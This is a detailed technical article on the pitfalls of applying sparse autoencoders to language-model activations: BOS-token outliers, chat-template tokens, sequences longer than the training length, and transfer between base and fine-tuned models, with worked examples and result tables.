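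The BOS token must still be in the host model's input because later tokens attend to it. Trainers remove only its activation, after the model has run. A user who deletes the token from the prompt to try to match the training data changes every later activation.

A few outliers can dominate a squared-error objective. Suppose 999 activations have norm 1 and one has norm 50. The squared norms add up to 999 + 2,500 = 3,499, and the outlier accounts for about 71% of the total. If squared error is proportional to squared norm, reducing the outlier's squared error by 4% lowers the training loss about as much as reducing the squared error on all the other activations by 10%.

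The outlier also affects the scaling constant. Under Gemma Scope's convention, the constant is the root mean square norm:

$$\sqrt{\frac{999 \times 1^2 + 50^2}{1{,}000}} \approx 1.87.$$

Without the outlier it would be 1. Llama Scope's convention uses the mean norm, which rises by only 5%:

$$\frac{999 \times 1 + 50}{1{,}000} \approx 1.05.$$

A user may need to estimate this constant if it isn't folded into the SAE's weights. If the trainers excluded the outlier and the user includes it, the root-mean-square constant will be 1.87 times too large, and ordinary activations will reach the SAE too small by the same factor. The mean-norm constant is less sensitive to outliers, but with one such outlier in every 64 tokens it would still be 1.77 times too large, compared with 6.3 times for the root-mean-square constant.

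### What the SAE does with an outlier

Training an SAE only on ordinary tokens does not fit it to the outlier's direction or size. If the SAE uses ReLU or JumpReLU, the outlier's large norm can activate thousands of latents, just as an input scaled far too large can. That is probably why ShayanShamsi counted 5,245 active latents on the first token of a Gemma prompt. Including that token would have raised the prompt's average L0 from about 105 to 167. A TopK SAE keeps only K latents, but their directions may be largely unrelated to the outlier's.

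Suppose a user splices in such a reconstruction from the toy SAE in the first section, with JumpReLU thresholds of 0.5 and a third input dimension that none of its latents cover. The SAE reconstructs the outlier (3, 0.4, 100) as (3, 0, 0). After normalization without learned gains, the next attention layer would normally receive about (0.05, 0.01, 1.73). With the SAE spliced in, it receives about (1.73, 0, 0), which is nearly perpendicular to the normal input and gives the token a different key.

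Changing that key can change what a head does at every later position. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and nine other tokens a score of 0. Softmax puts 94% of the weight on the first token:

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 9} \approx 0.94.$$

If the bad reconstruction lowers the first token's score to 0, each of the ten tokens gets 10% of the attention. The other nine had 0.6% each before, so the head now adds about 16 times as much of their values to the residual stream. The first token's own value vector has also changed and may no longer be small. Many heads rely on the same sink, so later layers receive errors from all of them.

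This problem affected the comparisons behind the 2024 counts. SAEs trained on one model in a base and chat pair failed to reconstruct the other model's outliers, and splicing in the reconstructions caused cascading errors. Most of the loss comparisons therefore excluded the outliers. Setting only a model's few largest activation values to zero can make its predictions collapse.

A single position can cause most of an SAE's delta loss, so a high delta loss doesn't by itself mean that the SAE reconstructs ordinary tokens badly. Leaving the first position out of the loss average doesn't fix this, because a bad reconstruction there raises the loss at later positions.

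### How outliers distort averages

Suppose an SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained on the 999 ordinary tokens from the earlier example. FVU over all 1,000 tokens depends mostly on what the SAE does with the outlier. (The mean activation is close to zero here and hardly affects the figures.)

| Treatment of the outlier | Squared error | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded from the average | 99.9 | 0.10 |
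| Reconstructed exactly | 99.9 | 0.03 |
| Reconstructed as zero | 2,599.9 | 0.74 |
| Reconstructed at three times its length | 10,099.9 | 2.89 |

If an SAE reconstructs the outlier well, its score overstates how well it reconstructs ordinary text. An SAE that never trained on the outlier can look useless. If a user's FVU is much higher than the published value, a sensible first step is to compare how the two evaluations handled the first token.

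How people compute the average also matters. He and colleagues define explained variance for a vector as

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2}.$$

If the user computes this for each token and then averages, an outlier counts no more than any other token. In the example, reconstructing the outlier as zero would lower average explained variance only from 90% to about 89.9%. Calculating explained variance from the total squared error and total squared norm instead gives about 26%. The formula also doesn't subtract the mean activation, so reproducing an offset shared by all tokens raises an SAE's score. The result generally doesn't equal 1 − FVU.

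Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this inflation in nine models. They trained TopK SAEs on middle-layer residual streams, excluding only padding, so the first tokens stayed in. Because of outliers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in these layers lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most.

If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, FVU splits into two parts:

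$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so PC1 contributes close to zero to the overall FVU. For GPT-2, PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance (w₁ = 0.97) and the SAEs left about 14% of the remaining variance unexplained, which gives an overall FVU of 0.03 × 0.14 ≈ 0.004. The SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

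Published SAEs also show the effect, though less strongly. In Gemma Scope 2, FVU outside PC1 is about 2.1 times the total FVU. Delisle and Tan found that normalization substantially reduced the difference in other releases. Scaling each token's activation vector to length 1, as OpenAI does, would reduce it in this way.

Excluding the first position works for some models but not others. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share was still 99.7%, so outliers at other positions must also contribute. A Qwen user who masks only the first token could still get a misleadingly low FVU.

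### When the BOS token is missing

Some tokenizers add a BOS token automatically, while others need a setting or an explicit token in the text. If the model expects BOS and the user leaves it out, the first ordinary token takes its place at position zero. Sun and colleagues found that so much of the vocabulary produces outlier activations there that, in the models they tested, this token will almost certainly produce them too.

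If the prompt has no BOS token, its first word takes the first position, and the SAE receives an outlier where the user expects an ordinary activation. Code that excludes BOS by its token ID keeps this word. With the prompt "Paris is the capital of France", the latents listed for "Paris" would mostly describe the first position, and a user might mistake them for latents about the city.

Running single words through a model is especially risky. Across several models, a word's activation was closer to its activations in real text when the word followed a BOS token than when it was run alone. Putting a random token first also helped, but in Gemma models BOS worked best, so another token isn't always a full substitute.

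How much a missing BOS token harms later activations probably depends on how the developers prepared the model's training text. Gu and colleagues explain that developers often join documents together and cut them into equal chunks, which can start with any token. A model trained this way has often had an ordinary word at position zero, but if a model always had BOS there, omitting it may make the model's predictions much worse.

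The user can also add BOS twice by accident, for example if a chat template includes it and the tokenizer adds another. Code that excludes only position zero would pass the second copy to the SAE. Printing the first few token IDs reveals both mistakes.

### Chat templates

A chat template wraps a conversation in fixed text that shows who is speaking. Gemma's template opens a user message with a turn marker, the word "user" and a newline.

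Lieberum and colleagues excluded this user prefix when they trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for the 9B chat model. They explain that its tokens have much larger norms than others and are the same in every document. They did train the SAEs on the prefix that opens the model's reply.

Excluding only BOS is therefore not enough with these SAEs. If the user keeps the prefix, a few tokens that are identical in every prompt can dominate FVU, and the latents they activate will appear in every conversation. A search for latents that distinguish chat prompts from plain text could then find latents that respond to the template rather than to the conversation.

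Conversations with several turns raise another problem because they repeat the user prefix before every user message, while each training document had only one, at the start. The later copies may have ordinary norms because they are far from the start, but the SAE never trained on them either. Measuring their norms shows whether they are outliers, though an ordinary norm doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction.

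### Masking, skipping or training on outliers

Masking is enough when the user only wants to read latents or compute averages. The user runs the host model on the full prompt, then drops the excluded positions from the results. Lieberum and colleagues masked special tokens before averaging their published metrics, so a user comparing L0 or FVU with those figures needs to do the same.

There are several ways to choose which positions to mask, and they fail in different cases:

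| Rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Exclude special tokens by ID | An ordinary word at position zero, newlines |
| Exclude position zero | Newlines, template prefixes, BOS in a left-padded prompt |
| Exclude activations above a norm threshold | Special tokens with ordinary norms |

Left padding adds padding tokens in front of shorter prompts so that every prompt in a batch has the same length. BOS might then be at position seven, and a rule that excludes position zero would remove a padding token and keep the outlier. A norm threshold avoids this problem, but it has to suit the model and should be set relative to the median norm rather than the mean, which outliers can raise. Combining the threshold with the trainers' own list of excluded tokens covers most cases.

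When splicing, the user also has to leave the outliers unreconstructed. At those positions, the host model keeps its original activation, and the SAE's output replaces the activation everywhere else:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \mathbf{x} & \text{at excluded positions} \\ \hat{\mathbf{x}} & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

Leaving the original activations in place at the excluded positions protects the attention sink from the SAE's errors there. Delta loss then measures only the damage from reconstructing the other tokens, which is the appropriate test for an SAE that never trained on outliers. The result isn't comparable with a delta loss that includes every position, so the user should report which positions they excluded.

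Training on the outliers lets an SAE process every position. This requires additional training, though fine-tuning an existing SAE can be enough. Including the outliers can also produce unreliable latents. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from different random seeds and ranked each SAE's latents by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. In the most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

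They trace this to the many ways an SAE can reconstruct PC1. It can use one latent that points along PC1, or several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. For example, (10, 0) is the sum of (5, 3) and (5, −3), but also of (5, 8) and (5, −8). These sums satisfy the TopK objective equally well, as long as the SAE stays within K latents. Removing one latent from such a pair breaks the cancellation, so that latent looks very important, even though another training run would produce a different pair.

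A small penalty on the size of the latents' values favours latents that point along PC1. On GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top latents with a match in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing L0 and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Starting training with one latent along PC1 raised the share to 68% but made the reconstruction worse.

Delisle and Tan recommend bypassing PC1 instead. If **v** is a vector of length 1 along PC1, they remove that component before the SAE and add it back afterwards:

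$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \text{SAE}\big(\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}\big) + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}.$$

In the affected models, the share of matched top latents rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Splicing in the new SAEs harmed the host model up to 44% less at the same K. Reconstruction error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% for the other models tested.

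Bypassing PC1 isn't a safe fix for an SAE trained without the bypass. Its weights were fitted to activations that contained PC1, so removing PC1 at use creates a new mismatch. An SAE trained with the bypass needs both the subtraction and the addition every time it is used, so the vector **v** has to come with the checkpoint, just like a scaling constant that isn't folded into the weights.

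## Sequences longer or shorter than those used in training

Sequence length can affect an SAE's inputs even though the SAE processes one token's activation at a time and never receives the whole sequence. The host model computes each activation from all the text before it, so an activation at position 4,000 can differ systematically from every activation at the first 100 positions.

### How position gets into the activation

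GPT-2 has a table of 1,024 learned vectors, one for each position. It adds the matching vector to each token's embedding, so the residual stream at position t starts as

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{e}_{\text{token}} + \mathbf{p}_t.$$

An SAE trained on 128-token sequences has met only 128 of these position vectors. The other 896 are new to it.

Most recent open models use rotary position embedding instead, which adds nothing to the residual stream. Each attention head rotates its queries and keys by angles that grow with position. As *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) sets out, a head with d dimensions turns its ith pair of dimensions at position m by the angle

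$$m\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = 10000^{-2i/d}.$$

If R_m is the rotation at position m, the attention score between a query at m and a key at n is

$$(R_m\mathbf{q})^\top (R_n\mathbf{k}) = \mathbf{q}^\top R_{n-m}\,\mathbf{k}.$$

The score depends only on the distance between the two tokens, so moving a whole text 500 positions later changes nothing.

The residual stream still contains information about position. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged the hidden states of TinyLlama variants at each position over about 32,000 texts. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves a positional vector. After the first layer, only the first four or so tokens had distinct positional vectors, but by the seventh layer, tokens at all positions did.

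Later tokens seem to get this information from the first few. In the rotary variant, removing the position-specific part of the first four tokens from the attention computation raised perplexity from 6.06 to over 1,000. Doing the same for tokens 4 to 256 raised it only to 6.11.

SAEs learn directions for position too. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found Gemma Scope latents that track the distance from the start of the context, the paragraph or the sentence. They used 1,024-token texts and looked for latents whose direction had a rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value with one of these distances. Latents that track distance from the start of the context appear throughout Gemma 2 2B, which uses rotary position embeddings. Training fits such a latent only to the positions in the training sequences, so on a longer text its value might keep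 rising, level off or fall.

### What attention adds over a long text

Activations at later positions also contain more information about the text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary from text to text. This dimension rose steadily with position in both models tested.

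They also found that the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. (In a space of 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, 500 random directions would account for about 22%.)

Standard SAEs do not allow for this growth because, as Lubana and colleagues point out, their training objective treats every position alike. If activations become richer, a TopK SAE leaves more out, because it uses the same K latents at position 1,000 as at position 10. A JumpReLU SAE can activate more latents. Some increase in error or L0 along a text is therefore normal, even within the training length.

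### Packed and separate documents

The training length alone doesn't tell the user what contexts the SAE trained on, because trainers cut up their text in different ways.

For Llama Scope, He and colleagues kept documents separate and cut each one to its first 1,024 tokens. An activation at position 900 therefore always comes from 900 tokens into a document, and the SAE never trains on activations past position 1,024. Late positions are rarer in the training data because short documents end early. For example, three documents of 200, 600 and 3,000 tokens supply three activations at each position up to 200, but only one at each position from 601 to 1,024.

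Other trainers pack documents into chunks of equal length, as developers often do when training language models, so every position is equally common. But a chunk can contain several documents, so a token at position 900 may be only 30 tokens into its own document, with unrelated text before it. The SAE's training data then includes late positions but fewer long, coherent contexts than the sequence length suggests.

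Finding out which method the trainers used can take some work. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes SAEs trained on fixed-length chunks with the default settings of the sparsify library, so a user would have to look up those defaults for the version used.

### Measurements beyond the training length

In a 2024 stress test, researchers applied Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, trained on 128-token sequences, to 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText in sequences of 1,024. L0, squared error and delta loss all looked ordinary up to position 128 and then rose steeply. The average at each position is noisy because it covers only about 98 sequences, but the effect was large.

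The SAE for layer 0 performed well only up to the training length, while one for a late layer performed well up to roughly 200 tokens. The SAEs for layers 1 to 4 deteriorated much more at late positions than those for later layers did.

A wrong scale can't explain this, since the activations at late positions were very slightly shorter than the earlier ones. At layer 0 the cause is almost certainly the position vectors. That SAE reads the sum of the token embedding and the position vector, before any attention, and the text was of the kind it had trained on. A user could confirm it by swapping in a familiar position s before encoding and undoing the swap afterwards:

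$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{p}_t + \mathbf{p}_s) + \mathbf{p}_t - \mathbf{p}_s.$$

The SAE then receives exactly the vector that the same token would have at position s.

This swap isn't exact at later layers, where attention and MLPs have already used the position vector. The explanation is also less certain there, because the original position vector makes up little of the later SAEs' input. Activations at layer 0 are about ten times smaller than at any later layer. One of the researchers suspected a more general problem, that the encoder can't distinguish its latents from noise in unfamiliar mixtures.

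Llama Scope did far better. He and colleagues took the 166 documents of more than 8,192 tokens in L-Eval, a benchmark for long-context models, and cut each to that length. In the last 1,024 tokens, the average squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 was 55 instead of 50. The error had levelled off by then. (L0 could rise because the converted SAEs use JumpReLU.)

Both tests went to eight times the training length, so the ratio doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that Llama uses rotary position embeddings. Another is that activations may change less between positions 1,000 and 8,000 than between 100 and 1,000, so training on 1,024 tokens would already cover most of the change. The models also differ in size and the SAEs in design, and the two tests can't separate these causes. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs were trained on even shorter sequences, of 64 tokens,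 and GPT-2 uses learned position embeddings, so I expect these SAEs to perform worse soon after position 64.

### Errors within the training length

Lieberum and colleagues measured how Gemma Scope's reconstruction error changes along a sequence, using SAEs with 131,000 latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. At all three sites the error starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. After that the sites differ:

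| Site | Error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention | Keeps rising, but almost flat after 100 tokens |
| MLP | Peaks around the tenth token, then falls slightly |
| Residual stream | Keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

They suggest that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text, while MLPs do more local work, such as recognizing short phrases. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear pattern, although it also seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens.

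Testing an SAE on short prompts can hide a mismatch. Suppose that an SAE, when used correctly, has an error of 0.05 on each of the first 10 tokens, 0.10 on each of the next 90 and 0.12 on each token after that. Its average error is 0.1175 over 1,000 tokens but only 0.075 over a 20-token prompt. If a mismatch raised every error by half, the average for the short prompt would be 0.1125, and a user comparing this with the published 0.1175 would conclude that the SAE was working correctly.

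L0 may also be lower on short prompts if more latents are active at later positions. FVU is harder to predict because the variance in its denominator also changes with position, and an unmasked first token has more weight in a short prompt. The safest comparison is on sequences as long as those in the published evaluation, or at the same positions.

### Beyond the host model's own limit

A prompt can also be too long for the host model. GPT-2 has no position embedding for a 1,025th token, so the code fails. A model with rotary position embeddings keeps running, but according to *Jet-Long* (2026), its slowest rotations reach angles that never occurred in training, and its attention spreads over more and more irrelevant tokens.

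In a head with 64 dimensions, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so it completes a full circle every six or seven tokens. The slowest pair turns by only 16° over 2,048 tokens and reaches 63° at 8,192 tokens. A model trained on 2,048 tokens was therefore never trained on angles between 16° and 63° for that pair.

Dong and colleagues tested model variants trained with a 2,048-token context on texts of 8,192 tokens. In most variants, the positional vectors changed rapidly after position 2,048 and perplexity rose. Both stayed stable in two variants that restrict attention to a nearby window. A user with a very long prompt should therefore check the host model's own loss by position before attributing a problem to the SAE.

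Some methods for extending the context compress the position numbers to keep the rotation angles within the range used in the model's training. If a setting divides every position by four, a token 100 places back gets the rotation for 25 places. This should change the activations in short prompts too, and the change isn't visible in the SAE's weights or input shapes.

### Length or kind of text

Long test documents usually differ from the training data in more than length. The 12% increase for Llama Scope was measured by comparing L-Eval documents with ordinary training text, so part of it may come from differences other than length. Comparing the last 1,024 tokens with the first 1,024 of the same documents would remove most of those other differences.

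A difference in the kind of text can easily produce an effect of this size. Lubana and colleagues trained SAEs on The Pile and tested them on web text, simple stories and code. For their TopK SAE, normalized error was 0.144 on web text and 0.155 on stories, an increase of about 8%. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 22% to 29%. Differences in Gemma Scope's delta loss on mathematics and multilingual text also suggest that the kind of text matters.

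The GPT-2 stress test included two benchmarks that help distinguish between the explanations. In Lambada, the model has to predict the last word of a short passage. In the Children's Book Test, it is given 20 sentences of a story and has to fill in a missing word in the next one, so the prompts are long for SAEs trained on 128 tokens. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each benchmark and spliced one SAE at a time into the model.

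| | GPT-2 small alone | With an early-layer SAE | With a late-layer SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada | 26.6% correct | Little change | Appreciably worse |
| Children's Book Test | 41.9% correct | About 0% at the early layers | About two-thirds of the original accuracy |

Both benchmarks use narrative text, but the early layers do well on the short passages and fail completely on the long ones. This fits the OpenWebText result, where early layers degraded most beyond the training length, and makes it unlikely that narrative text itself causes the failure.

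Length may not be the whole explanation. At layers 2 to 5, some Children's Book prompts had unusually large activations, and splicing in the SAE greatly lowered the probability of the right answer. On OpenWebText, activations became slightly smaller at late positions, so something other than length probably caused the large activations on these prompts.

Reasoning traces and agent transcripts raise the same difficulty, because they can run far beyond 8,192 tokens and their wording also differs from that of web pages. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points to recurring cue words such as "wait", which can activate latents regardless of the reasoning around them. A higher L0 late in a trace could come from its length, its vocabulary or both.

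All three length measurements date from 2024, and none used such transcripts. Some newer projects train SAEs specifically for this material. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) describes SAEs trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages activations over a span of tokens before encoding, which removes much of the detail tied to individual positions. Neither shows how well an ordinary SAE trained on short sequences would work on the same text.

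### A controlled test

To isolate length, a user can score the same 128 tokens every time and change only what comes before them:

| Before the scored tokens | What changes |
|---|---|
| More of the same document | Position and relevant context |
| Unrelated text | Position and irrelevant context |
| Nothing, but with higher position numbers | Position alone |

The host model, BOS token, precision, masking rule and the variance used to normalize the error should all stay the same throughout. If the variance is not held fixed, a change in the activations' spread could look like a change in reconstruction quality.

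The last row works for GPT-2, where the user can assign positions 500 to 627 to a 128-token text. In a rotary model, shifting every position equally leaves the attention scores unchanged, so any change in the SAE's results beyond rounding error means the code has a bug.

A fuller experiment would also vary the training length. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes close to this design. It describes SAEs trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M with sequences of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens and a roughly fixed number of tokens per update. These SAEs learn a coefficient for how strongly each latent persists from token to token, and its median rose only from 0.122 to 0.151 across the five lengths. This result is encouraging for that one property, but it doesn't show how well the 32-token SAE reconstructs activations on a 512-token text. Testing each of the five SAEs at all five lengths on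 the same documents would measure that.

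## Reconstruction on chat and fine-tuned models

Researchers usually train SAEs on a base model, but many users want to study its chat version. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from pretraining documents run through the base version of GPT-4o. It then applied the SAE to activations from conversations run through post-trained versions of the model.

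Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model with a chat model introduces three changes. Post-training has updated the host model's weights, the text shifts from web pages and books to questions and answers, and the input includes template tokens that are rare in pretraining text. Each change can make reconstruction worse, but they need different remedies. If the weights are the problem, the user needs an SAE trained on the chat model. If the text is the problem, even an SAE trained on the chat model can do badly. If only the template tokens are the problem, masking a few positions may be enough.

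Few tests change only one of the three factors. He et al. point out that Anthropic came close to doing so with its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic trained the SAEs on pretraining text run through the instruction-tuned model, so the model's weights were the same when it applied the SAEs to chat tasks, and they worked well.

### Why most directions survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. The residual stream is the sum of the embedding **e** and the sublayer outputs **o**₁, **o**₂ and so on, so its change is the sum of their changes:

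$$\mathbf{r}' - \mathbf{r} = \Delta\mathbf{e} + \sum_i \Delta\mathbf{o}_i.$$

Suppose sixteen sublayers each add a vector of length 1, at right angles to one another. Their sum has length 4. If fine-tuning changes each output by 0.05, in directions unrelated to one another, the changes add up to √16 × 0.05 = 0.2, or 5% of the sum's length, which turns the sum by at most 3°. If all sixteen changes point the same way, they add up to 0.8, or 20%, and can turn the sum by about 11°.

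Even in the second case, the new part has only 4% of the original vector's squared length. An SAE with no latents for the new part would leave that additional 4% unexplained, but its other latents would still work. Real changes can be larger because each sublayer also reads a residual stream that earlier sublayers have altered.

Another reason fine-tuning may keep the old directions is that later layers depend on them. If the direction for French text moved, every later component that uses it would have to change too. Making the direction stronger or weaker takes a much smaller update.

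### Swapping SAEs between base and chat models

The 2024 study that counted outliers also tested transfer on the same three pairs of models. For each pair, one SAE was trained on the base model and another on the chat model, using The Pile and a middle layer of the residual stream. Both SAEs were then applied to both models. The test text also came from The Pile and had no chat formatting, so only the model weights changed. The table shows the results for two of the pairs, excluding outlier tokens.

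| Activations from | SAE trained on | L0 | Variance explained | Loss without SAE | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Base model | 95 | 68.1% | 1.51 | 0.12 |
| | Chat model | 72 | 52.6% | 1.51 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 1.70 | 0.08 |
| | Base model | 126 | 60.9% | 1.70 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 22 | 74.4% | 2.29 | 0.36 |
| | Chat model | 44 | 69.9% | 2.29 | 0.38 |
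| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat model | 27 | 76.1% | 2.99 | 0.43 |
| | Base model | 18 | 59.2% | 2.99 | 0.24 |

On Mistral 7B Instruct, the base-model SAE raises the loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the chat model's own SAE. But the base-model SAE's reconstruction is noticeably worse, leaving 39.1% of the variance unexplained instead of 30.8%, even though it uses 25 more latents per token.

For Mistral, SAEs transfer worse from the chat model to the base model than in the other direction. The chat-model SAE raises the base model's loss by 0.28, more than twice as much as the base model's own SAE does. It also activates fewer latents on the base model than on the chat model. For Qwen, the base-model SAE activates fewer latents and explains much less variance on the chat model than on the base model. A difference in activation scale between the base and chat models would produce this pattern.

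Outliers make transfer much less successful. When the researchers included them, the base-model SAE's delta loss on Qwen Chat rose from 0.24 to 0.70, while the chat model's own SAE stayed at 0.43. Variance explained by the base-model SAE fell from 59.2% to −160%. On Mistral 7B Instruct, its delta loss rose only from 0.10 to 0.14, but variance explained fell from 60.9% to 32.2%. (Briefly fine-tuning the SAEs on chat-model activations largely repaired this.)

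### When a poor reconstruction lowers the loss

The Qwen Chat result in the table looks wrong. The base-model SAE explains 17 percentage points less variance than the chat model's own SAE, but it raises the loss by only 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the chat model's SAE.

A possible explanation is that the base-model SAE partly undoes the post-training. Both chat models predict The Pile worse than their base models do. A base-model SAE may have no latents for what post-training added, so its reconstruction omits some of it. The spliced model may then act more like the base model, which predicts this text better, and that improvement would hide some of the harm from reconstruction errors.

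Results on user prompts fit this explanation. When the researchers spliced the base-model SAE into Qwen Chat at the tokens of the user's message, the loss fell from 4.20 to 3.69, whereas the chat-model SAE raised it to 6.55. Lieberum and colleagues also found that base-model SAEs could lower the loss of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on user prompts. They explain that post-training teaches a model to write good replies, not to predict users' messages, so the model won't necessarily predict them well.

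A small delta loss on web text or user prompts is therefore weak evidence that a base-model SAE preserves what is distinctive about a chat model. Delta loss on the chat model's own replies is a better test, because it should rise if the SAE's reconstruction removes the effects of post-training.

### Separating the text from the weights

The 2024 researchers also generated replies to about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset used for training chat models. They spliced in each SAE only at the reply tokens and again left out outliers. Both SAEs for each model were trained on The Pile, so neither had an advantage from its training data.

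| Host model | SAE trained on | Variance explained, The Pile | Variance explained, replies | Delta loss, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Chat model | 69.2% | 54.4% | 0.30 |
| | Base model | 60.9% | 49.7% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat model | 76.1% | 66.6% | 0.58 |
| | Base model | 59.2% | 57.0% | 0.69 |

The base-model SAE now does worse on both measures for both models, though the difference in loss is small for Mistral.

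For Mistral, changing the text reduces explained variance more than changing the model's weights. The chat-model SAE explains 14.8 percentage points less variance on replies than on The Pile. Replacing it with the base-model SAE lowers explained variance by 8.3 points on The Pile and 4.7 on replies. A user who trained a new SAE on the chat model but kept the old training text would recover only the smaller part of the loss.

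The results differ for Qwen. Its chat-model SAE loses 9.5 points when the text changes, while the base-model SAE does 16.9 points worse than the chat-model SAE on The Pile and 9.6 points worse on replies. Neither model's figures are much help in judging the effect of template tokens, because the text and the chat formatting changed at the same time.

The delta losses on replies aren't comparable with those on The Pile. The researchers generated the replies by always choosing the most likely token, so Mistral's loss on them started at only 0.16, and an increase of 0.30 nearly triples it.

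### When the fine-tuned model is too different

Transfer failed for the third pair, the base and chat versions of Gemma 1 2B. On the chat model, the base-model SAE had an FVU of about 16 and an L0 of 219, compared with 60 for the chat model's own SAE. Splicing it in raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12, not far below the 12.45 from replacing the activations with zeros.

The chat-model SAE did even worse on the base model. It activated 6,928 of its 32,768 latents per token on average and raised the loss from 2.11 to 98.30, so zeros would have been a far better reconstruction. These results also exclude outliers, so the BOS token can't be the direct cause.

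The researchers attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the weights of the two Gemma models. This explanation makes sense, but it rests on one failed pair. Lieberum and colleagues found good transfer on Gemma 2, so the problem isn't common to all Gemma models.

A student project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the test to models fine-tuned for particular subjects. It applied one base-model SAE at layer 8 of MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a Mistral 7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and another at layer 6 of a Gemma 1 2B fine-tuned on Python code. It tested each SAE on text from that SAE's training dataset and excluded outliers when measuring loss and explained variance.

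| Host model | Cosine similarity to base | L0 | Variance explained | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | | 83 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.96 | 90 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 1 2B | | 54 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 1 2B, Python | 0.67 | 85 | −10.27 | 4.21 |

The cosine similarity compares the activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the same tokens. A value of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 15°, which is smaller than the 25° to 34° between the closest neighbouring layers in Pythia. For the Python model, the angle is about 48°.

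In both pairs, the activations were almost identical at the first token and became less similar over the next few. This is probably because the outlier vector at the first token barely changes during fine-tuning. Averaging over very short prompts would therefore make two models look more alike than they are.

We can't learn much from either result about mathematics or code as subjects. The Python model began as Gemma's chat version, and the 2024 test had already shown that base-model SAEs fail on that version. The Python training may have made reconstruction worse or barely changed it. The project also didn't test the models on mathematics or code, so the Mistral result shows only that the SAE still works on ordinary text after the weights have changed.

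L0 was a weak sign of the Gemma failure. It rose by about 60%, which could be mistaken for a difference between datasets, while FVU rose from 0.03 to 11.27. The share of latents that never activated was a clearer sign. It fell from 48.1% on the base model to 0.1% on the Python model, so nearly half of the SAE's latents activated on the Python model but not on the base model.

### Why loss transfers better than reconstruction

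Lieberum and colleagues tested transfer on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. They sampled 1,024 replies from its chat version, using prompts from Gemini 1.0 Ultra's fine-tuning data. They reconstructed the activations with base-model SAEs and with SAEs trained on the chat model. The base-model SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the chat-model SAEs did, but the gap in FVU was wider.

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features stronger or weaker, while adding some new ones specific to chat. If the new features have little influence on the next token, an autoencoder that misses them would have a higher FVU without much effect on the language model's loss.

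For example, suppose the chat model's activations have a total variance of 110, with 100 in directions shared with the base model and 10 in new directions. Both SAEs miss 20 of the 100, but only the chat-model SAE captures the other 10. Its FVU is 20/110 ≈ 0.18, while the base-model SAE's is 30/110 ≈ 0.27. If later layers hardly use the new directions for prediction, splicing in either SAE has nearly the same effect on the loss.

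Directions with little effect on average loss can still matter for behaviour. The first few tokens of a reply may determine whether the model answers or refuses. If splicing raises the loss by 2 on one of these tokens and leaves the rest of a 200-token reply unaffected, the average loss rises by only 0.01. Delta loss would therefore be small even though the error would matter a lot to someone studying refusals.

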